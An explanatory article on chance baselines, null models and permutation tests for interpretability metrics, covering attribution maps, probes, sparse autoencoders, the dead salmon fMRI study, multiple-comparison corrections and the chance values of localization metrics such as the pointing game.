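# Chance baselines and null models for interpretability evaluation metrics

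## Why does an interpretability score need a chance baseline?

Interpretability research tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training on examples and not from a programmer. Nobody can therefore learn from the code why the network labelled one photograph "heron" or chose one word over another. In this field, an explanation is a simpler object that stands in for part of that arithmetic, such as a picture, a list of components or a sentence. Researchers now have methods that produce thousands of explanations, and they judge these methods by scores. A chance baseline is the average score that a metric gives to explanations produced at random. Without it, readers can't tell whether a method does better than chance. On a test with four options per question, for example, 25% is a poor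 mark because random guessing earns that on average.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) sorts interpretability work on language models into feature attribution, probing, mechanistic interpretability and natural-language explanation. These four families produce most of the objects that need scoring.

An attribution map gives each pixel of an image, or each token (a word or piece of a word) of a text, a number for how much it mattered to the output. When the map is laid over the image in colour, it is called a heatmap. A common way to get the numbers is to remove a part of the input and record how far the output drops. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, write this drop as e = f(x) − f(x∖S), where f is the model, x the input and S the part removed. Removing a pixel means replacing it with something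 else, such as grey or a blur. Attribution researchers often call that substitute a "baseline" too, but "replacement value" is safer because it is harder to confuse with a baseline score.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites those activations as a few active units from a large dictionary. Each unit is called a latent, and researchers hope it stands for one recognizable thing. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers credit with some behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. A written explanation is a phrase, such as "active on the names of French cities", meant to describe a neuron or latent and now usually written by a language model.

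### Scores without an answer key

A metric of explanation quality assigns a number to an explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines the evaluation of a written explanation as a function that takes a network, a set of inputs and a text description and returns a single score, higher for a better description. For attribution maps, localization metrics score how well the map falls on a region that people have marked, such as the outline of an animal. Faithfulness metrics score how well an explanation matches what the model uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a systematic review that found more than 400 metrics in 41 families, and they take this number as a sign that the field has not agreed on what to measure.

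The disagreement persists because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare against. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the world, and the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned anything sensible. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a heatmap that highlights the water explains the network correctly, but a localization metric based on outlines of boats will give it a low score.

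Most evaluations try to check an explanation against the features the network actually used, but researchers don't know what those are. If they did, they would not need the method. Deletion experiments on natural images only partly solve this problem, because whatever is deleted must be replaced with some value, and the resulting image can be unlike anything the network saw in training. Synthetic datasets avoid this but are less realistic. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are also hard to evaluate without known features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who had invested heavily in SAEs themselves, concede that there is no list of "true" features to compare with. They add that SAEs clearly find far more structure than one would expect by random chance. That may well be right, but testing it requires measuring how much structure chance alone would produce.

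### What a hit rate of 70% is worth

In an invented example, a heatmap method runs on 200 photographs of dogs, and the hottest pixel lies on the dog in 70% of them. The photographs are close-ups, and the dog fills 65% of the average picture. This share is the base rate, the proportion of pixels that count as correct. A pixel picked at random lands on the dog 65% of the time, so the chance baseline is also 65%. With only 200 photographs, the score from random picking varies by about three points either way, so the heatmap's five-point lead is weak evidence that it does better than chance. If the dogs had filled only 10% of the average picture, the same 70% would have been impressive.

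Photographers also tend to put the dog in the middle. If the central pixel lies on the dog in 80% of the pictures, always pointing at the centre beats the heatmap by ten points. A fixed rule like this, which ignores the model, is a trivial baseline. It can score well above the chance baseline because it exploits regularities in the data that a random explanation misses.

Now suppose the researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers, run the same heatmap method on the result, and score 69%. They have built a null model, which is a version of the model, the data or the explanation that lacks the structure being claimed and keeps the rest. Here they removed the training but kept the photographs, the architecture and the heatmap method. Any of these might favour dogs for reasons unrelated to learning if, for instance, the method tends to highlight sharp edges and the dogs have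 more of those than the lawn. Training added only one point to the score.

Written explanations can go wrong in the same way. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active on pets, and six test images: dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo. One popular score for a description is the share of the images activating the neuron that fit the description. "Pet" scores a perfect 1, but so does "animal", which anyone could have proposed without looking at the neuron, since all six images show one. A stricter score, intersection over union, divides the number of images where the description fits and the neuron is active by the number where at least one of the two holds. "Animal" still scores 0.5 on this measure, which is simply the share of images on which the neuron is active.

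Physicists often try to describe a complicated system with a few variables, and one standard test of such a description is whether those variables predict their own future. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applied this test to a description that maps every state of the system to zero. This description contains no information about the system, but its future values are perfectly predictable because they are always zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of an undefined value in the computation. More data would not have helped, since a constant stays predictable over any length of time.

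### The dead salmon

The best-known null in this literature is a scan of a salmon, made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygenation across the brain, which the scanner divides into small cubes called voxels. Craig Bennett and colleagues wanted to test their scanner on something with varied tissue. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, they tried a pumpkin and a Cornish game hen before Bennett bought a whole Atlantic salmon. They ran the experimental task on the salmon as well as the test scans, then set the data aside until one of them needed an example of improper analysis for a seminar.

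The result became a conference poster, Bennett, Baird and colleagues' *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009). The experimenters showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with twelve seconds of rest. The analysis tested each voxel separately for a difference in signal between photographs and rest, and counted a voxel as active if p was below 0.001 and the voxel belonged to a cluster of at least three. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed. Several of them formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity.

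At a significance threshold of 0.001, pure noise passes about one test in a thousand, so 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives, and the 130,000 voxels of a typical human scan about 130. Requiring significant voxels to form a cluster helps less than it seems to. Noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, partly because standard processing blurs the images, so false positives come in clumps that look like brain regions.

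The analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. One kind of correction limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. Another limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Bennett and colleagues applied both, and no active voxels remained, even when they relaxed the limits to 0.25.

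These corrections were already in every major software package. In the journal article that followed under the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that 74% of the 2008 fMRI studies in *NeuroImage* had used one, as had between 60% and 75% of those in four other journals. Scientific American reported that by the time the salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, the researchers put the share of studies without a correction at about 10%.

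Many people drew a broader conclusion from the salmon poster than Bennett and his coauthors did. Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that the poster was aimed at the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected statistics. *Go Figure* (2025) complains that others keep citing it as proof that fMRI itself is unreliable, and blames the poster's only brain image, which showed the fish only before correction. Because the original data have disappeared, *Go Figure* repeated the experiment with another dead salmon and a flashing checkerboard, and again found clusters before correction and none after.

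### What interpretability researchers took from the fish

The salmon is a null model in the sense above. The scanner, photographs and software are all in place, but there is no mind that could judge emotions. The nearest equivalent for a neural network is a randomized network, which has the same architecture but random values for some or all of its weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean a case where a full analysis of a system with no relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. It collects reports of such cases for attribution maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits, and adds its own small example, in which a language model with random weights appears to contain components that track whether a film review is positive.

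The analogy is imperfect because spurious results are harder to rule out in a randomized network than in a dead fish. The fish's scans contain only noise, so a better test against zero solves the problem. But random layers preserve much of the structure of the real sentences they process. Two occurrences of the same word still produce similar activations, and a probe can use that similarity to tell nouns from verbs even though the network hasn't learned any grammar. The probe's accuracy will be far above chance, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies these as the hard cases, where effects are large relative to chance but not relative to a randomized network. Detecting them requires a null model, because a chance baseline alone is too low.

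*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported broadly similar quality scores for SAEs on random and trained language models, and some readers called the result a dead salmon for SAEs. Several participants objected in a forum thread about the comparison, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*. One suggested that latents from a random network often respond to a single word, which makes them easy to describe and lets them score well even though they are uninteresting. Anthropic had run a random-weights control in its own SAE work in 2023 and could make little sense of the latents that were not of this single-word kind. If the objectors are right, the fault lies more with the score than with the autoencoder, much as the original salmon study showed a problem with an analysis rather than with the scanner.

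### What can be randomized

Researchers who want a null have four places to put the randomness:

- The explanation: draw a heatmap, a circuit or a description at random, matched in size to the real one.
- The model's weights: re-initialize all of them, or one layer at a time, and explain what results, as in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).
- The labels or the data: shuffle the labels, train a network on them and explain that network, a test that *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes alongside weight randomization.
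- The tool that does the explaining: keep parts of it at random values, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did with autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

A heatmap of random pixels looks like static, so almost any real method will beat it on smoothness alone. Heatmaps from a randomized network are still smooth, which makes them a different baseline. Using a randomized network also differs from running a permutation test, which shuffles labels, features or explanations many times and checks where the real score falls among the shuffled ones. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which uses small language models to predict recordings of human brain activity, calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing trained models with these shows how much training adds beyond the architecture, the tokenization, and the fitted step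 that turns activations into predictions.

Random weights are also useful when the explainer is a commercial AI system whose internals outsiders cannot randomize. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude has to work out what task a small network performs from its weights. Some of the networks are untrained, and every prompt includes the identically worded option "untrained / random weights". If Claude confidently names a task for an untrained network, the answer came from its expectations about what such networks usually do.

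## How is a score corrected for chance?

Suppose a researcher has a written description of one latent. A language model reads the description and predicts whether the latent is active in each of a set of text passages. It gets 80% of them right, so the description scores 0.80. The researcher then repeats the test on the same latent with descriptions of other latents, picked at random, and these average 0.50. Now suppose that in a second network the real description also scores 0.80, but the random ones average 0.75 because many latents there respond to similar text. The same score should count for less in the second network, and there are several ways to calculate how much less.

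The simplest correction is to subtract the chance baseline, also called the null mean. This leaves 0.30 in the first network and 0.05 in the second. The difference is easy to read because it has the same units as the original score. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, used this correction to check MMStar, a set of questions meant to be unanswerable without their images. On 20.2% of the questions, three AI models were on average exactly as accurate without the image as with it. Some of these ties would happen by luck. When Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the no-image results across questions, ties still made up 17.0% on average, so the excess was only 3.2 percentage points. The excess also varied less across different selections of the three models, by 4.6 points compared with 14.2 for the raw share.

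### Rescaling the difference

A lead of 0.05 means more when the null mean is 0.94 than when it is 0.50, because at 0.94 there is hardly any room left to improve. The chance-corrected score therefore divides the lead by the largest lead possible:

(s − s₀) / (s_max − s₀)

Here s is the observed score, s₀ the null mean and s_max the best possible score. If s_max is 1, the description's corrected score is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 in the first network and 0.05/0.25 = 0.20 in the second. A corrected score of zero means the description does no better than chance, and a negative one means it does worse.

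The formula is much older than interpretability research. In 1960, Jacob Cohen published a version, now called Cohen's kappa, for two raters who sort the same items into categories. In kappa, s is the share of items on which the raters agree. The baseline s₀ is the share expected if each rater assigned items to categories at random but kept the same number in each category.

Hubert and Arabie applied the same correction to clusterings in 1985 (recounted in Gates and Ahn, 2017, *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*). A clustering divides a set of items into groups, and the Rand index measures how similar two clusterings are. It is the share of pairs of items that both clusterings put together or both keep apart. If two people each divide 100 items at random into ten groups of ten, they will agree on about 83% of the pairs, mostly because both keep most pairs apart. The corrected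 score, called the adjusted Rand index, is 0 at that level of agreement.

Rescaling can make good agreement look poor. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two veterinary ophthalmologists who each judged, for 60 dogs, whether the left eye was healthy enough for the dog to breed. They agreed on 53 of the 60, or 88%, yet kappa was only 0.18. Since both passed nearly every eye, chance alone would have produced 86% agreement. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that about half the eyes passed but the number of agreements stayed the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

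Part of the problem is that the true ceiling was below 1. One examiner passed 58 eyes and the other 53, so they had to disagree on at least five. With those totals, kappa could not have exceeded 0.41. Explanations can also have a low ceiling. If the latent in the example is active on some passages for no reason that words could capture, even a perfect description might score only 0.85. With 0.85 as s_max, the corrected score rises from 0.60 to 0.86 in the first network and from 0.20 to 0.50 in the second. Researchers often don't know the true ceiling, so they should at least report which value they used. The corrected score is also unstable when the null mean is close to the ceiling. In the second network, with a ceiling of 0.85, one extra point of raw score adds ten points to the corrected score.

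### Taking the spread into account

Unlike the two calculations so far, the standardized effect accounts for the spread of the random scores. It is (s − s₀)/sd, where sd is the standard deviation of the random scores. The win rate, which is the share of random explanations that the real one beats, also depends on the spread. The table applies all four measures to the description that scores 0.80, assuming the random scores are normally distributed.

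| Measure | Null mean 0.50, sd 0.10 | Null mean 0.75, sd 0.10 | Null mean 0.75, sd 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rescaled score (s_max = 1) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standardized effect | 3.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Win rate | 99.9% | 69% | over 99.9% |

The lead of 0.05 in the last column has a larger standardized effect than the lead of 0.30 in the first. Chance would almost never produce the 0.05 lead, but it is still small. Chance scores often have a tiny spread because many scores are averages over thousands of examples, and averaging reduces random variation.

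*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how large a lead over chance can be when measured in standard deviations. In one experiment, probes were trained to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations. Even on the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any layer has processed them, the probes beat random guessing by about 100 standard deviations, yet they explained less than half of the variation in location. In the final layers, they beat probes on networks with randomized layers by about 25 standard deviations, although the trained layers had improved the predictions only slightly.

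The win rate has a different weakness. It is 100% whenever an explanation beats every random one, no matter by how much. It is best to report the null mean, the spread and the number of random draws next to the raw score, so that readers can work out most of these measures themselves.

### A permutation test, step by step

A permutation test turns the comparison into a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. In the running example, the null hypothesis is that the description has no more to do with its latent than a borrowed one does. The test goes like this:

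1. Compute the score of the real explanation, here 0.80.
2. Shuffle the link between explanations and the things they explain, here by giving the latent a description that belongs to another one.
3. Compute the score again in exactly the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B null scores.
5. Count the null scores at least as high as the real one, call this number b, and compute p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

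With 99 shuffles and a spread of 0.10, most likely none of the first network's null scores reaches 0.80, which gives p = 1/100 = 0.01. In the second network, about 31 null scores reach 0.80, so p is about 0.32.

The 1 counts the real score, which under the null hypothesis is one more random draw. The real score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 scores, so the probability that it lands in the top b + 1 places is (b + 1)/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under certain conditions, one being that the shuffles differ from one another and from the original. If the same shuffle can come up twice, the formula is slightly too cautious, and more so when few distinct arrangements exist.

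Many researchers have used b/B instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake often in genetics and note that many textbooks recommend it. b/B is an unbiased estimate of the probability that a random score is at least as high as the real one, but using it as the p-value makes a test reject true null hypotheses too often. With 20 shuffles, b/B is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1, which happens by luck 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time.

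The error is more serious when there are many tests, because b/B can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth imagine testing 30,000 genes, none related to the disease under study, with 1,000 shuffles per gene. About 30 genes will get a p-value of zero, and they will remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons, because zero is below every threshold.

With the correct formula, the smallest possible p-value from B draws is 1/(B + 1). A p-value below 0.05 therefore requires at least 20 draws, since 19 can only reach 0.05 exactly. Degtiarev and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for the excess on MMStar, the lowest possible with their 999 shuffles. This means that no shuffle produced as many ties as the real data, and the true probability may be far smaller.

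*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the test remains valid with few draws, which is useful when each draw means training a network again. However, using fewer draws makes real effects easier to miss. With 20 draws, a single random score above the real one raises p to 0.095. The test in *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares the words an attribution method picks with random sets of words. In one of the paper's examples, the real set beats 46 of 50 random ones, but p is 5/51, or about 0.10, despite a win rate of 92%.

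### What a shuffle has to preserve

*Permutation importance* (Altmann et al., 2010) is an early example of using shuffling to correct explanations. It studies random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each tree sorts examples using a series of questions about their features, such as "is the patient over 40?", and the forest combines the trees' predictions by vote or average. A common importance score for a feature is the total improvement in sorting from questions about that feature.

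This score has no natural zero. In the usual version, described in *Exploratory integration of near-infrared spectroscopy with clinical data*, the importances of all features add up to 1, even if the forest trained on pure noise. With 20 features, the average importance is 0.05 whether or not any of them predicts the outcome. Some features also get more than their share by luck. A feature with many categories, such as a postcode, allows more questions than a yes/no feature, and with enough questions, some will seem to help.

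Altmann and colleagues shuffled the outcomes, so that each patient received another patient's diagnosis, for example. They then retrained the forest and recorded the importance of every feature, repeating this many times to give each feature its own null distribution. The postcode would now need a higher importance score than the yes/no feature to be significant. In simulations, uninformative features did not get significant p-values, and the method still found informative ones. Because retraining is slow, Altmann and colleagues also proposed fitting a standard curve, such as a normal distribution, to the null scores and reading the p-value off the curve. According to *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, the purpose was to reduce the number of shuffles needed. A fitted curve can give p-values below 1/(B + 1), but these depend on the shape of the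 curve's tail, where there are no shuffled scores.

Shuffling the outcome preserves the relations among the features, but shuffling a single feature breaks its relations with the others. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* explains how this can inflate the feature's measured importance. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. Shuffling only the number of rooms produces one-room mansions and tiny houses with twelve rooms. The model will do badly on these partly because no such houses exist, so the number of rooms will seem important even if it adds nothing once the floor area is known. The shuffle breaks the link between rooms and floor area as well as the link between rooms and price, and the test doesn't show which break made the predictions worse.

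A good shuffle breaks only the link being tested. Degtiarev and colleagues applied the same shuffle to all three models, which preserved each model's accuracy and the models' tendency to fail on the same questions. The shuffle broke only the match between a question's results with and without the image.

A random baseline should also match the size of the intervention. If switching off a unit with very large activations changes the network's output a lot, switching off any other unit with activations that large might have had the same effect. The random units used for comparison should therefore have activations of similar size, just as a random set of words should contain as many words as the real one.

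A null can also preserve too much. The usual adjusted Rand index compares two clusterings with random ones that have the same group sizes. But k-means, probably the most common clustering method, fixes only the number of groups, and their sizes can vary widely from run to run. Gates and Ahn derived the correction for nulls that let the sizes vary, and found that the choice of null could change which pairs of clusterings ranked as most similar. They also warn against nulls that are "too random", full of clusterings very unlike those in the problem being studied. A corrected score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states which null was used.

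### Testing many explanations at once

Researchers usually test more than one explanation, which makes a false positive more likely. The false positives in the dead salmon scan disappeared when Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of voxels, and the same corrections work for the number of latents, neurons or words tested.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate within 0.05 across m tests by accepting only results with p at or below 0.05/m. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with k × 0.05/m. It then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and accepts that result and all those before it.

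Suppose five descriptions have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.015, 0.035 and 0.30. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, so the first two pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four pass. Benjamini-Hochberg makes sense for a first screening, when someone will check the descriptions that pass anyway. Bonferroni is the better choice when a single false claim would be a serious problem.

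Both rules need enough shuffles. For 1,000 latents, the Bonferroni limit is 0.00005, and no p-value can get that low with fewer than 19,999 shuffles per latent. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so every latent would fail, however good its description. Benjamini-Hochberg is less strict, but its limit doesn't reach 0.001 until the twentieth place in the ranking, so either at least 20 latents pass or none do.

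### The best of many candidates

A high score is also more likely to arise by chance when it is the best of many. Suppose the researcher in the first network tested 100 candidate descriptions of the latent and reported only the best, which scored 0.80. With a null mean of 0.50 and a spread of 0.10, a single random description reaches 0.80 about once in 740 tries. But the best of 100 independent random descriptions averages about 0.75 and reaches 0.80 about 13% of the time. After such a search, the first network's score is hardly better evidence than the second's.

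A fair comparison repeats the search in each null draw. The researcher scores 100 random descriptions, keeps the best score from each draw, and compares 0.80 with the distribution of those best scores. This also accounts for similarity among the candidates if the random ones are equally alike, because a hundred near-copies amount to only a few separate tries and raise the best random score less. Candidates that the researcher tried and discarded count as part of the search. The problem grows with the number of candidates, and someone searching a sparse autoencoder for the latent that best matches a concept may be choosing among tens of thousands.

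Comparing the best scores is harder when the candidates differ in kind. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) discusses picking, from many clusterings, the one closest to a known correct answer. Some common similarity measures tend to favour clusterings with many groups. Subtracting each candidate's null mean may not remove this bias, because candidates whose random scores vary more will win more often by luck even if the averages are equal. Then dividing by the spread of the random scores reduces the bias, and Romano and colleagues report that this helps when the dataset is small.

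### Regions picked from the data

Suppose a researcher has heatmaps for two groups of photographs, finds the patch where the groups differ most, and runs an ordinary significance test on that patch with the same photographs. The test assumes that the researcher chose the patch in advance, but the researcher chose it because it differed most, and the most different patch would often look significant even in pure noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2009 work by Vul and colleagues on how this kind of circular analysis in neuroscience produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

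Selective inference corrects the p-value for the choice of which description to test. The corrected p-value is the probability that a random description scores at least as high as the observed one, given that it scores high enough to be tested. In the first network, suppose the researcher tests a description only if it scores at least 0.70 on the data. About 2.3% of random descriptions score at least 0.70, and about 0.14% score at least 0.80. So about 6% of the random descriptions that the researcher would have tested score 0.80 or more. For a description that scores 0.80, the correct p-value is 0.06, while the ordinary calculation gives 0.001.

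For a patch of a heatmap, this calculation is much harder, because it requires working out which other data would have led to the same patch. One simpler solution is to pick the patch on half of the photographs and test it on the other half, although each step then has less data. Another is to keep all the photographs, shuffle their group labels, and search again for the most different patch after every shuffle, as with the 100 descriptions.

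## How well does a blind guess do on localization metrics?

For attribution maps, the chance baseline of a localization metric depends mostly on the base rate, which is the share *a* of the image that the marked region covers. People mark this region by tracing the object or drawing a box around it. A blind guess, made without looking at the image or the network, can match the region quite well.

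### Five metrics and their chance values

The pointing game is the test from the invented dog photographs. Its score is the share of hits, which are images where the map's highest pixel lies on the object. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced it partly because it needs little processing of the maps, which makes very different methods easier to compare. The chance value is the base rate, a.

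*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) proposed two metrics that use more of the map. Relevance mass accuracy is the sum of the map's values inside the object divided by the sum over the whole image. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the map's K highest pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object.

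The chance value of both metrics is again a, the fraction of positions the object covers. Shuffling the pixels of a map with no negative values gives each position the same share of the total on average, so the object holds a fraction a of the total. On average, it also contains a fraction a of the top K pixels. These averages are the same whether the original map is a smooth cloud or a single bright dot, although the dot's mass accuracy on any one image is either 0 or 1.

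Intersection over union (IoU), used earlier to score descriptions, compares areas here. The researcher turns the map into a mask by keeping the pixels above some threshold, then divides the area the mask shares with the object by the total area the two cover. If the object covers a fraction a of the image and a random mask covers a fraction b, the shared area is about ab and the total area is about a + b − ab. For a mask as large as the object, b equals a, and the ratio is a²/(2a − a²), or a/(2 − a).

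A blindly placed mask has an expected IoU below a, the fraction of the image that the object covers, but larger masks score higher. A mask that covers the whole image has an IoU of a, so the best blind guess is to highlight everything. Many studies draw a box around the mask and count a success if its IoU with the object's box is at least 0.5. A box around the entire image passes this test whenever the object's box fills at least half the image. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, looked for the best threshold for two heatmap methods on this kind of test. For both methods it was 0.05, the lowest value they tried, which gives the largest masks.

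Pixel average precision avoids the choice of a single threshold. The threshold is lowered from the hottest pixel to the coldest, and each step gives a precision (the share of selected pixels that are on the object) and a recall (the share of the object's pixels selected so far). The score is the average of these precisions, each weighted by the recall added at that step. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) computes the score separately for each object class and averages over the classes. A random map has a precision of about *a*, the share of all pixels that are on the object, at every threshold, so its score is also about *a*.

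| Metric | Chance value | a = 0.25 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | a | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | a | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | a | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Pixel average precision | about a | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| IoU, random mask of the object's size | about a/(2 − a) | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| IoU, mask covering the whole image | a | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With the rescaling formula from the previous section, a pointing score of 0.60 becomes 0.47 when the object covers a quarter of the image and 0.20 when it covers half. Against a random mask the same size as the object, an IoU of 0.40 becomes 0.30 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. Where objects vary in size, the chance value of the pointing game is the average of a, the fraction of each image the object covers. For IoU, it is the average of the per-image values of a/(2 − a).

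Raw scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports a relevance mass accuracy of 0.711 on ImageNet for one of its new attribution methods. With the same settings, the method scored 0.459 on Pascal VOC 2012. A rival method with no adjustable settings fell from 0.615 to 0.413, so the images probably account for most of the drop. Smaller objects alone would be enough to lower the scores.

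### Margins, ties and coarse maps

The value a is correct only if a hit means that a single pixel lands exactly on the object, but in practice the rules are often looser. Zhang and colleagues extended every marked region by a margin of 15 pixels because one of the methods they tested, class activation mapping (CAM), produced maps only 7 pixels across on the shorter side. CAM builds its heatmap from the network's last layer of image features, which has a very low resolution. Without a margin, a small error in scaling up the map could turn a hit into a miss.

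The margin also makes blind hits more likely. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a square object 112 pixels wide covers 25% of the area. Adding 15 pixels on each side raises that to 40%. For an object half as wide, the share rises from 6% to 15%. The margin stayed in use after its original purpose no longer applied. Nguyen and colleagues still used 15 pixels in 2021 because it was the default in their software.

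Bounding boxes have a similar effect, because a random pixel lands in the box more often than on the object itself. A ball fills 79% of its box, and a bicycle or a giraffe fills much less. If the image contains several objects of the target class, a hit on any of them counts, so a is their combined area.

A less obvious problem is that several pixels can tie for the highest value. KernelSHAP and LIME, two popular attribution methods, divide the image into patches called superpixels, hide different combinations of them and estimate from the network's responses how much each patch matters. All pixels in a patch get the same value, so every pixel in the top patch ties for the maximum. The evaluation software used in *Playing the Network Backward* counts a hit if at least one of the tied pixels lies on the object. Under this rule, a map with the same value everywhere would get a perfect score.

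For example, a 224-pixel square image divides into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The 112-pixel object from before, placed in the centre, covers a quarter of the image but touches 25 of the 49 patches, so a map that picks a patch at random scores 51%. If the evaluation instead draws one pixel at random from the winning patch, chance goes back to 25%.

*Playing the Network Backward* compared the loose and strict rules on 565 ImageNet photographs. On a vision transformer, the highest-scoring patch in KernelSHAP's maps typically had about 1,000 pixels. KernelSHAP led the pointing game with 0.961 under the loose rule, but scored 0.833 under the strict rule, which draws a single pixel from the patch. LIME fell from 0.897 to 0.693. Most other methods had a single highest pixel, so their scores did not change. The paper also tested two older networks. A superpixel method came first on all three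 networks under the loose rule, but on none of them under the strict rule.

Another way to make the comparison fair is to make every map equally coarse. When *Playing the Network Backward* averaged all maps over squares of 16 by 16 pixels, the best method on the vision transformer was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the network's output backward, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it. The averaging raised this version's score from 0.873 to 0.968.

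Some of that gain comes from the looser target. The centred object touches 64 of the 196 squares, so chance is 33%. But for an object like this one, the rescaled score would still rise from 0.83 to 0.95. Averaging probably helped mostly by removing isolated bright pixels, since a single one can determine the result of the pointing game. Pointing scores for maps of different coarseness should not be ranked together without a correction.

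### Pointing at the centre

A fixed guess at the centre can do much better than a random one. In the first published table of pointing-game results, from a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on VOC07 and 27.7% on COCO. The table covers 4,952 VOC07 test images, with boxes around the objects, and 40,137 COCO images, with outlines around objects from 80 categories. For each category present in an image, the researchers told the method what to look for, so the network's classification mistakes did not count.

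The paper's own method, excitation backprop, sends a signal from the output back through the network along positive weights only. To locate an elephant, for example, the contrastive version also computes a map for "not an elephant" and subtracts it from the map for "elephant". The table also includes the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and an early version of LRP.

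The next table rescales some of these results with the centre as baseline. The difficult subset contains only images where objects of the target category cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present.

| Method and network | VOC07 | Rescaled | Difficult subset | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.5% | 0 | 42.6% | 0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop, GoogleNet | 85.1% | 0.51 | 72.3% | 0.52 |
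| Gradient, GoogleNet | 79.3% | 0.32 | 61.4% | 0.33 |
| Gradient, VGG16 | 76.0% | 0.21 | 56.8% | 0.25 |
| LRP, CNN-S | 68.1% | −0.05 | 41.3% | −0.02 |

LRP's 68.1% is 1.4 points below the centre guess in the first row, though it would look respectable without that comparison. The gap is small and may be due to luck, but there is no sign that these maps located objects any better than guessing the centre. On COCO, where objects are less central, the same combination beat the centre guess by 4.8 points.

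The raw scores fall by 13 to 27 points on the difficult subset, while the rescaled scores change little. A rescaled score of 0.51 can be read as the method finding the object in 51% of cases and doing as well as a centre guess in the rest. On that reading, the best method was about equally good on both sets of pictures, and its raw score fell mainly because it had fewer lucky hits on the difficult ones. The same happened on COCO, where its raw scores of 53.8% and 48.3% both rescale to 0.36.

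The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues had each method draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, with an IoU of at least 0.5 counting as a success. Contrastive excitation backprop failed on 57.0% of images, while the version without the subtraction failed on 38.7%. The subtraction leaves just the most distinctive part of the object, such as an animal's head, which is enough for pointing but not for drawing a box around the whole object.

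### A blob in the middle

For metrics that need a full map, the equivalent of pointing at the centre is a round blob that is brightest in the middle of the image and fades outward. Its width doesn't affect pixel average precision, which depends only on how the pixels rank by brightness.

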